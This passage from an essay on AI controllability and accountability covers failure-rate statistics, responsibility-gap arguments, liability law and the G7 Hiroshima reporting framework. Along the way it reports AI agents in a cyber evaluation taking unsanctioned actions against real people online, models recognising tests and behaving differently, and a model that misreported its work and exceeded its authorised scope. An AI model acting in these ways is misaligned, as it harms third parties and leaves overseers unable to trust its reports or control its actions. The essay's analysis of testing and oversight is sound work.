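| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures not ruled out in a million uses |
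|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

Three million runs may be feasible for a system that answers in a second, but they are much harder for an agent that works for hours on each task, and control matters most for agents. The number of runs can also be misleading, because a developer that repeats the same purchase 300 times learns little about other purchases.

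### Ten of 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cyber evaluation in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

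Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. Even if every run had been a fair and independent trial, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14.4%, a threefold range (95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions).

The average also hides large differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took no such action in 44 runs combined. By the rule of three, their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%, so this result is weak evidence that they are safer.

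The 8.2% figure doesn't measure how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. To see what the models could do at their most capable, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests and behaviour. The public can't buy the models in that configuration. A shopping assistant that can reach only three suppliers' websites has far fewer ways to cause trouble.

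The task also pushed the agents towards unusual solutions. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the intended route as impossible. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage agents to go out of bounds, though some did so even with correct instructions. AISI had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

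The runs were also not independent. Some agents found and reused what earlier agents had left online, so one bad run could make another more likely. The 122 runs therefore provide less information than 122 independent trials would, and the true margin of error is wider than the Wilson interval.

AISI says that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, but that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings. This is a smaller claim than a rate, but the evidence for it is much better, because one confirmed case is enough to show that something can happen. No number of clean runs could rule the behaviour out.

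### When tests differ from use

The rule of three and the Wilson interval account for chance in test results, but they don't correct for testing the wrong thing. If customers use a system differently from the testers, running more tests gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate under the testers' use, which may differ from the rate under the customers' use.

AISI's conditions were looser than ordinary use, so its result probably overstates the danger to the public. Most developers test under conditions easier than ordinary use, so their results probably understate it. A tester may give the shopping assistant clear instructions and a supplier's website that causes no problems, while customers write ambiguous requests and send it to sites that nobody at the company has seen. Customers also connect it to mailboxes and calendars containing years of confusing material. The company may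 also change the model a month after testing, so that the results no longer describe the product it sells.

Testers can't always remove these differences by making tests more realistic. AISI gave its agents open internet access for realism, and as a result they reached real people. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also began in a cyber evaluation. AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring, which should make its tests safer but may also make them less realistic.

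A harder problem is that the model may recognise a test. Unlike an ordinary machine, which behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, an AI model responds to everything in its input, including signs that a task is artificial, such as an invented company name or a problem that is too neat. Melo and colleagues describe a more serious possibility, in which a model pursues the intended objective during training and switches to another once in use. Passing tests would then be no evidence of how the model behaves after release.

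The statistics are weaker if the assistant recognises even some of its tests as tests. Suppose it recognised 270 of the developer's 300 clean runs. Only the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and 30 clean runs leave an upper bound of about 10% rather than 1%. But the developer wouldn't know which 30 to count. It could search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

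Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that treats its surroundings as a fictional exercise may do things it wouldn't do to real people. AISI can't say when its agents realized that their actions were real, or how far they treated the whole scenario as fiction, and its findings so far are mixed. So a tester who suspects that a model recognized the test may not know in which direction to correct the result.

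Testing is still useful despite these problems. A failure in a realistic test is a good reason to fix something, and a developer can compare its test results with what happens after release. If the assistant makes one unwanted order in 1,000 test purchases and customers report ten in 1,000, the developer learns that its tests are too easy. It can learn this only if customers notice the errors and have somewhere to report them.

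### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers

So far, "failure" has meant that the system does something unwanted. Controllability also depends on what people can do once that happens, which a developer can measure more directly. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published ISO/IEC TS 8200, the controllability specification mentioned in the first section. It mainly gives guidance for design and use, and its terms describe control more exactly than the guidelines do.

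In the specification, the controller is whoever exercises control, which may be an authorised human or another external agent. Control points are the places where the controller can act on the system. For the shopping assistant, these might be the approval button, the setting that revokes access to the mailbox and the off switch. The definition applies regardless of who should be in charge, so a developer still has to say whether the controller is the customer, the company's own staff or another program.

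Its main topics are these:

- **State observability and transition.** A controller needs to know what the system is doing and be able to move it to a different state. An assistant that displays "working" both when it compares prices and when it pays gives the user no basis for stepping in.
- **Transfer of control and its cost.** Control transfer is a handover of control points from one controller to another, and it uses time, energy and other resources. The cost of control also includes side effects outside the system. If a user halts an order halfway, the supplier may already have packed the goods.
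- **Uncertainty during transfer.** Either the system or the person may be in an unclear position during a handover. The user may think that she has taken over while the assistant is still completing a payment. By definition, an uncertain state counts as unsafe.
- **Verification and validation.** The specification distinguishes functional from non-functional testing of controllability, includes validation after the fact, and has annexes with examples of how to document the results.

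Treating uncertain states as unsafe is a good but demanding rule. Under this rule, a developer that did not know whether its stop function would work in some condition would have to treat a system in that condition as unsafe until it found out.

The AISI incident shows why observing and stopping need separate tests. After the alert on 28 July, AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July. Nobody had built live monitoring for this evaluation, so it was general security monitoring that detected them. The control points worked well once someone used them, but a test of stopping speed alone would have missed the delay of about three days before the alert.

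### What a developer can say about control

What a developer can support depends on how it words the claim. These are some claims that the maker of the shopping assistant might want to make:

| Claim | Can the developer support it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "No order above €200 goes through without approval." | Yes | Proof or inspection of the software that controls every route to payment |
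| "We ran 300 test purchases and saw no unwanted order." | Yes | Records of all the tests, including how the developer chose them |
| "Under those conditions, at most about 1% of purchases go wrong." | Yes, at 95% confidence | Independent runs of the same version |
| "An operator can stop all new orders within ten seconds." | Yes, for the situations tried | Timed drills, some of them while the system is busy or faulty |
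| "Customers will see at most 1% of purchases go wrong." | Only with more evidence | Grounds for thinking that tests resemble use, and monitoring after release |
| "The assistant behaves the same when nobody is testing it." | Only in part | Comparison with real use, which can reveal differences but not exclude them |
| "The assistant will always remain under human control." | No | No amount of testing is enough, and nobody has a proof for such a broad claim |

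The defensible claims specify a version, conditions and a method, so an outsider can ask for the test records or repeat the drill. Outsiders have no way to check the last claim, which China's 2021 norms call for.

If a developer reports that it found no sign that its model recognises tests, the value of that report depends on how hard the developer looked and whether its method would have detected such recognition. The developer can check the method by planting obvious signs of a test and seeing whether its reviewers notice the model responding to them.

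"The assistant is safe enough to release" is a different kind of claim because it also depends on a decision about how many unwanted orders are acceptable, and to whom. A developer can explain its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, but it cannot derive that decision from test results alone.

A developer can also change what it can claim by changing the design. If ordinary software with a fixed spending limit places the orders, the developer can prove that the limit holds. If the assistant pays by itself, the developer can offer only test results, and a customer would need to know how closely the tests resembled her own purchases.

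## What a developer answers for when control is not guaranteed

A developer that can offer only test results knows that its system will sometimes fail, but not when. Philosophers disagree about whether the developer is responsible for these failures, since it seems unfair to blame anyone for what they could not control.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that society must either stop using machines that learn or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. His argument has five premises:

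1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had suitable control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. If someone burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
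3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, in response to surroundings that its maker cannot predict. If it uses a neural network, nobody can read what it has learned.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, because it knows more than they do, or because an expert would cost too much.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

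Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible. In one of his examples, an elevator system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the company.

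The first premise is much more convincing when responsibility means deserving blame than when it means being able to explain oneself. Matthias begins with both meanings. A responsible person either should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or deserves reactions such as resentment or praise. The elevator company did not foresee the wait, but it can still explain what it believed about its product and why it sold it. The gap is therefore narrower for accountability than for blame.

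The third premise only partly fits today's AI. Many developers freeze a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, before they release it, so the model doesn't keep changing as the elevator does. But they still can't read the model's rules from those weights or predict individual failures.

In 1996, eight years before Matthias, Helen Nissenbaum described a similar problem in a way that left more room for a remedy. She identified four barriers to accountability. One is the problem of many hands. The others are that people excuse software errors, or "bugs", as unavoidable, that they blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and that the technology industry enjoys ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, revisits these barriers and discusses how to weaken them, which makes sense only if they come from habits and institutions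 rather than from the nature of the machines.

Matthias would probably deny that he is making the "bugs" excuse. He argues that a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so they are not just product flaws. He may be right about errors in general, but a developer might still have been able to prevent a particular error or limit the damage. The scapegoat barrier applies equally to AI agents. If an agent orders forty laptops instead of four, "the agent exceeded its instructions" may be accurate, but it leaves out the company that let the agent pay.

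### The decision to release

A developer that can't control each action of its AI system still controls whether to build it, what powers to give it and when to release it. If an assistant buys forty laptops that nobody at the company decided to buy, somebody there still decided to sell an assistant that could buy them. The developer can be held responsible for such decisions, just as we blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting out exhausted, even though he had no control at the moment of the crash.

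Matthias partly accepts this. In a footnote, he says an elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling its product if the manual didn't properly warn of the dangers. But he calls this a different point and adds that a safe alternative might not have existed. He also thinks statistics don't help, because a figure such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against errors.

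He is right about a single elevator ride, but a developer deciding whether to release a system is deciding about all of its uses. Suppose a shopping assistant exceeds its instructions in 1% of orders, and customers place 10,000 orders a month. The developer does not know which orders will go wrong, but it should expect about 100 each month. The failure rate is therefore among the most important facts in deciding whether to release the assistant.

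The developer therefore has to explain what it knew about the failures, what benefits it thought would justify them, and who it expected to bear the losses. It also has to explain why it rejected the alternatives, such as releasing the assistant later or having it propose orders without paying for them.

This explanation doesn't cover kinds of failure that the developer never considered. If the assistant published a customer's budget on a public website and nobody had thought to test for that, the developer did not knowingly accept the risk. A fair account also has to include how hard the developer looked for risks, because judging developers only by what they knew would reward companies that test very little and so know of very few limits.

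### Duties of conduct and duties of result

Lawyers, particularly in France, distinguish a duty of conduct, which is to take proper care, from a duty of result, which is to bring about a stated outcome. A surgeon normally has a duty of conduct, so she hasn't broken it merely because the patient dies. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel has a duty of result, so careful driving doesn't excuse him if the parcel never arrives.

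A developer can honestly accept a duty of result for a spending limit that ordinary software enforces, but not for everything an AI model does. For the rest, it can accept a duty of conduct. This avoids both the absolute promises and the weak verbs found in the guidelines.

Negligence is a breach of the duty of care that causes harm, and the hard part is deciding how much care was due. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that American courts often consider an industry's customs but do not have to accept them. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver, which was common at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

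The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later turned this kind of comparison into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that 1% of the assistant's orders go wrong and that the average loss is €300. The expected loss is then 0.01 × €300, or €3 per order. If asking the customer to confirm each order takes €0.50 worth of her time and catches nearly every mistake, the developer will struggle to justify leaving the confirmation out. If the assistant buys only pencils and the average loss is €2, the expected loss is two cents, and confirming every order would cost more than it saved. The formula is less useful for harms that are hard to price, such as a breach of confidence.

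To show that it took proper care, a developer has to explain which tests it ran, which precautions it considered and how it responded to warnings. OpenAI provides some of this information in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The company says it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools, at significant computing cost. This spending is some evidence of care, but a forum would also want to know how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches.

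Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the US AI Risk Management Framework, already have potential legal weight because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable. That would make the standards much harder to ignore. But reasonable practice is harder to identify for a new technology. The tugboat court could compare the price of a radio with the value of a cargo, but often nobody yet knows how well a safeguard for an AI agent works.

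A developer's account of its careful conduct, however complete, does not compensate the customer for her loss. If the developer did everything it reasonably could and the assistant still ordered forty laptops, she has no negligence claim against the developer.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was careful. Legal systems commonly apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities and a weaker form of it to defective products. In a product case, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless.

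Strict liability avoids most of Matthias's objection, because a company can owe money without deserving blame. He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. He also accepts that somebody has to bear the cost of an accident that is nobody's fault, and mentions taxation and insurance as ways to spread it, to which strict liability can be added. If 100 of 10,000 monthly orders failed at €300 each, the developer would owe €30,000 a month, or €3 per order. It could add this to its price, and it would have a reason to fix any fault that cost less to repair than to compensate for.

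The approach is weaker when losses are larger than anyone can pay. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get compensation quickly, but the damage could far exceed it. Nuclear operators also remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should likewise stay responsible when others misuse their systems. The security rule is closer to a duty of conduct than to strict liability, since it depends on what the operator failed to do.

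A strictly liable developer has very little to explain, since it can pay without finding out what went wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that an exclusive focus on liability overlooks other useful aspects of responsibility. Kun treats updating the AI as a separate step after the sanction, because accountability is supposed to improve future behaviour. Refunding faulty laptops indefinitely may be an acceptable business decision, but it would not be acceptable to keep paying compensation for medical errors without fixing their cause. Penalties under laws such as California's SB 53, by contrast, punish a developer without compensating its customer.

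### Who answers for the forty laptops

Suppose a developer provides its shopping assistant to a purchasing firm and discloses that the assistant exceeded its instructions in 1% of test orders. The firm offers the assistant to its customers. One customer, a research leader, asks for four laptops at €1,000 each, and the assistant orders forty. The laptop seller takes back the extra thirty-six but keeps 15% of their price as a fee, so the research leader loses €5,400.

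| Party | The decision to release or use the assistant | Duty of conduct | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why it released an assistant that it expected to fail in 1% of orders | Whether it tested properly and built in a spending limit | The €5,400, if the law places the cost on the maker |
| Deploying firm | Why it let this assistant pay for its customers' orders | Whether it used the limit, passed on the warning and acted quickly on the complaint | The €5,400, if the law places the cost on the seller, which may then claim it from the developer |
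| User | Why she delegated the purchase, if she knew of the 1% rate | Whether her request was clear and she checked what she was asked to approve | Nothing to the companies, but she keeps the loss if neither of them is liable |

How much each party has to answer for depends on a few facts. If the developer built a spending limit and the firm switched it off to make shopping smoother, the firm has the most to answer for. If the developer offered no limit, the firm still has to explain why it gave the assistant a payment card, but the developer has to explain why it sold a product that was so hard to make safe. If the user typed "40" by mistake, the assistant followed its instructions and the 1% rate is irrelevant. The companies need records to establish any of this, and they hold most of those records.

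The user is responsible for her request but not for the failure rate. She could not have known that this order would be the one in a hundred that went wrong. If the firm showed her a clear confirmation screen and she approved forty laptops without reading it, she is partly responsible, though a firm that shows such a screen fifty times a day should expect people to stop reading it.

Product liability law often excludes purely financial losses like this one, so who bears the €5,400 loss may depend on terms of service that the user never negotiated. Even if those terms determine who pays, the developer and the firm still owe her an explanation.

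### Disclosure as a precaution and as an excuse

The developer's disclosure of the 1% rate helps its customers, because a purchasing firm that knows the rate can cap spending, buy insurance or keep the assistant away from expensive orders. Disclosure also shouldn't be treated simply as an admission of fault, because if a company that publishes its failure rate is always worse off than one that never measures it, developers will stop measuring.

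But disclosure can become an excuse. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use where there is no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer isn't responsible for a false alarm if the program's limitations are clearly known beforehand. The design choice is easy to defend, but it matters who knew about the limitations. The clinic may have read about the false alarms, but a patient who is told she has cancer probably hasn't, and she may have no other clinic to go to.

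In Matthias's account, an operating manual transfers control to the operator because it describes what the machine will do, so the operator can act on it. A notice that one order in a hundred will go wrong doesn't identify which one. Unless the user also has a way to catch the mistake, the notice gives her hardly any control, so it should not transfer much responsibility to her either.

A forum can ask several things to tell a useful disclosure from an excuse:

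- **Is it specific?** "The assistant sometimes multiplies quantities when a supplier sells in packs" gives the user something to look for. "AI can make mistakes" does not.
- **Did the developer measure it?** A rate should come with the version, the test conditions and the margin of error.
- **Is it tied to a decision?** The developer should say what it changed because of the limit, or why it released the system unchanged.
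- **Can the reader act on it?** A warning about wrong quantities is much more useful next to a spending limit.
- **Did it reach the people at risk?** A supplier that packs forty laptops bears some of the cost, and may never have heard of the assistant's failure rate.
- **Does the developer revise it?** If complaints suggest that the real rate is 3%, a notice that still says 1% is misleading.

The 1% figure in the laptop case passes few of these tests because it comes without the conditions, the kinds of failure or any decision based on it.

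Even a specific, measured figure can give the wrong impression. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking in simulated cyber scenarios. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

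Both results may be correct. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model's awareness of the simulation could have affected its behaviour. But a firm that saw only the 0% result would have a poor idea of what the model might do in other settings. A developer that relies on its disclosures should publish the unfavourable results alongside the favourable ones.

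### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users about its work.

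Jain also described a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this greater persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. Jain's account properly explains the release decision because it includes both the model's failings and what OpenAI would have gained by tolerating them.

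The decision also weakens Matthias's claim that society can't do without such machines. Society may well want AI agents, but it did not need this one in October. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so customers still had the technology when OpenAI held back Astra's successor, though OpenAI lost some time and sales.

OpenAI's explanation is weaker on measurement. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify the evaluations. Without the scores or the threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the model had narrowly missed the threshold or fallen far below it.

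Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off. On the same day, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. According to the card's safety overview, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results harder to trust.

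One of the two reasons Jain gave for shelving GPT-6.1 was how the model reported its work. The problem in GPT-6.2 may be milder or different, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it. But the company should explain why a decline in honest reporting helped to stop one release and not the next. Customers would need both models' scores on the same tests to judge whether OpenAI had changed its standard for release.

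## How reports under the Hiroshima Process work

OpenAI chose what to publish about GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, which made the two models hard to compare. One remedy is to ask every developer the same questions. The G7 countries do this through the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which their leaders launched at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023. It consists mainly of a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI and a voluntary framework for reporting publicly on how they follow it.

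### The Code of Conduct

The G7 agreed on the code later in 2023. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, list its 11 actions. In shortened form, developers should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release;
2. find and reduce vulnerabilities after release and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse;
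3. publicly report what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
4. work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks;
6. invest in security, including protection against insiders;
7. where technically feasible, help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
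8. prioritise research that reduces risks;
9. prioritise systems that address major problems such as the climate crisis, health and education;
10. help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them;
11. take appropriate care over input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Only action 3 mentions accountability, which public reporting is supposed to increase. None of the 11 actions mentions human control or shutdown, although Japan, which chaired the G7 in 2023, had proposed controllability to the same countries in 2016. A developer that cannot reliably stop its system could report this as a risk under action 1 or a limitation under action 3, but nothing in the actions specifically requires it to discuss shutdown.

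### From questionnaire to publication

The G7 asked the OECD to develop a framework for organisations to report on how they apply the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft in the summer of 2024. The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for two American organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines the first version of the questionnaire. That version had 39 questions in seven sections, on evaluating risks, managing risks and security, transparency about advanced systems, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. No section was specifically about control. A developer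 would probably describe its stop button in the section on managing risks, and any failure of the button in the section on incidents.

The OECD accepted reports from organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI. The organisations had to be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. Bogen and colleagues point out that this rule excluded companies in countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima Process.

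The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes what happens to a report:

1. The organisation answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
2. The OECD Secretariat checks that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions and that its links and other supporting materials are accessible.
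3. The OECD publishes the whole report online and lists the organisation, with its logo, under a "HAIP Brand".
4. The organisation reports again at least every 12 months. The OECD may ask for additional information in the meantime, including material that it will not publish.

The OECD Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and the OECD had the same rule under version 1. Listing a company does not endorse its practices or certify that it complies with the code.

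The three formal checks are easy to pass. An organisation can answer a question with "not applicable", as TELUS Digital reasonably did for several sections because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. The Secretariat would not object if a company that did deploy them gave the same answer. The link check confirms only that a page exists, so the page may not support the answer, and the company can rewrite the page later.

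The OECD can delist an organisation that stops reporting, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. Delisting removes the organisation from a web page. The Secretariat does not examine the substance of reports, so someone else, perhaps a journalist, a customer or an employee, would normally have to discover an inaccuracy.

The OECD is therefore only partly a forum in Bovens's sense. It can ask questions, and delisting is at least a small consequence, but it does not judge the answers. Readers can judge the answers but have no right to a reply from the developer.

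### Why reporting might change behaviour

The argument for reporting starts from the fact that developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scheme for sharing safety information about the most capable models and gave three reasons why it could reduce risk.

One reason for reporting is that people learn from failures. If a company reports that its shopping assistant ordered forty laptops instead of four because the supplier sells them in packs of ten, its competitors can test for the same fault before their customers discover it. Kolt and colleagues also wanted developers to report near misses, which the incident databases of the time did not track.

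Reporting could also make developers more careful. A company that must show others its safety results has a reason to get good ones, and a careless company comes under pressure to copy more careful ones. Kolt and colleagues expected this to work because outside experts could verify the claims. Without verification, a company can earn much the same reputation just by describing its practices well.

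Their remaining reason is that governments cannot design sensible rules for technology they do not understand. They mention that early drafts of the EU's AI Act failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose models that many AI products depend on.

The proposed scheme would give different readers different information. Governments would get details of training runs and planned uses. Other developers and independent experts would get information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but no commercially sensitive details. Developers would receive this information only if they also contributed. Competitors might learn about an embarrassing incident without learning which developer was involved.

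Hiroshima reports mostly lack this separation because the OECD publishes them in full. This helps public accountability, since a person harmed by an AI system can read the same report as a minister. But competitors, attackers and claimants' lawyers can read it too, so the developer has good reasons to leave out the details that a government would find most useful. The OECD's power to request unpublished material could help, although the material would go to the OECD rather than to a regulator.

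Kolt and colleagues expected some developers to misreport, by accident or on purpose. They also worried that a legal duty to disclose test results would discourage companies from testing thoroughly. They suggested that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. In a regulated scheme, the law could protect developers from liability arising from their reports but punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Approved auditors could help detect such misreporting.

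A US executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report training activities and safety test results to the federal government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, shortly before the OECD opened its voluntary reporting framework.

### How many organisations reported

Official pages give different totals for the first round because they count reports at different dates.

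| Number of organisations | What the number counts |
|---|---|
| 19 | Reports in the OECD's first publication, in April 2025 |
| 20 | Reports by June 2025, which the OECD analysed |
| 24 | Reports by late November 2025, which Bogen and colleagues studied |
| 25 | All participants under version 1 by 1 May 2026 |

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the first 19 organisations to report, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives dated totals of 20 and 25. The figures conflict because the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page wrongly describes 25 reports as the initial round and as the material for its 2025 analysis. Only 24 organisations had reported two months after that analysis came out, and the Indian company Infosys later became the 25th.

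The group includes some of the world's leading AI developers, Japanese telecommunications companies, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, and a preparatory school in South Korea. According to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, Anthropic's report has 10 pages, the school's 14, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. These differences show how freely organisations interpreted the same questions, but page counts are a poor measure of openness because a short report may link to long documents.

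Meta is not included in any of these totals, although it helped to develop the framework. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the framework's design had reported by the time of Bogen and colleagues' study. Because the framework is voluntary, outsiders get no report from a developer that chooses not to take part.

### The OECD's analysis

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks*, in which Perset and Fialho Esposito synthesised what the 20 organisations had written on each of the framework's topics. They presented their findings as preliminary, and the findings describe what the organisations reported about themselves.

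The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the main results. Many organisations use AI tools to help test other AI, as well as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Large technology companies focus more than other organisations on risks to society as a whole. Technical labels for AI-generated content, such as watermarks, are still rare outside a few large firms.

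Companies also differ in whom they inform. Those that sell to consumers publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclose information through contracts. Contact with governments and academics is common, but contact with civil society is less developed. This is worrying for third parties, who have no contract with the company and often depend on civil society groups to speak for them.

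The OECD (2025) announced in its press release that leading AI developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The analysis shows only that the developers report taking such steps. They volunteered to take part and may be more careful than other companies, or better at public relations, and no one measured whether their systems had become safer.

### What participants say they gained

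Several participants told the OECD that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. It also helped them compare themselves with other companies.

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) heard much the same when they interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. Many interviewees valued the internal coordination, even when the report was meant for outsiders. Some wrote for international bodies, some for regulators, some for business customers and some for the general public, including students looking for jobs.

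Better coordination is perhaps the most believable of the benefits that supporters expect, because it does not depend on anyone reading the report. Suppose the employee who fills in the questionnaire asks the engineers whether they can stop an order after the shopping assistant has started paying, and nobody knows. The company has learned something important even if its published answer is bland. But the company is only examining itself, and the customer with forty laptops still has no one to question.

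Even the internal benefit depends on how a company writes its answers. In the handbook by Ema and colleagues, Koichi Takagi of the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI explains that the company gave the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Employees then checked the drafts, and the company consulted its departments and obtained executives' approval. This method is efficient and avoids leaking secrets, but it also means that the first draft contained only information that outsiders could already find.

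### Business's case for voluntary reporting

Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, supports voluntary reporting in a common format in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025). Such a format would make companies' safeguards easier to compare and spread good practice. Companies that operate in several countries would also benefit from more consistent rules and expectations across those countries.

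Small companies can also afford voluntary reporting, partly because it requires no formal audit. Governments can start it quickly and learn from the answers before they write rules. These advantages are especially useful while no one knows what a good standard for AI agents would look like.

Companies are much less keen on being scored. When Ema and colleagues presented draft criteria and a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several participants objected strongly. They feared that a ranking would drive organisations away and penalise honesty. The second fear is reasonable as long as nobody verifies the reports, because a company that admits it has not yet tested its stop button would score worse than one that claims, without evidence, to have excellent human oversight.

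However, this is also an argument for verification, because a company would lose much less by being honest if someone checked the claims. Ema and colleagues accept that checking the integrity of the information is important, but suggest that external audits might work better outside the Hiroshima framework, so that they do not discourage participation.

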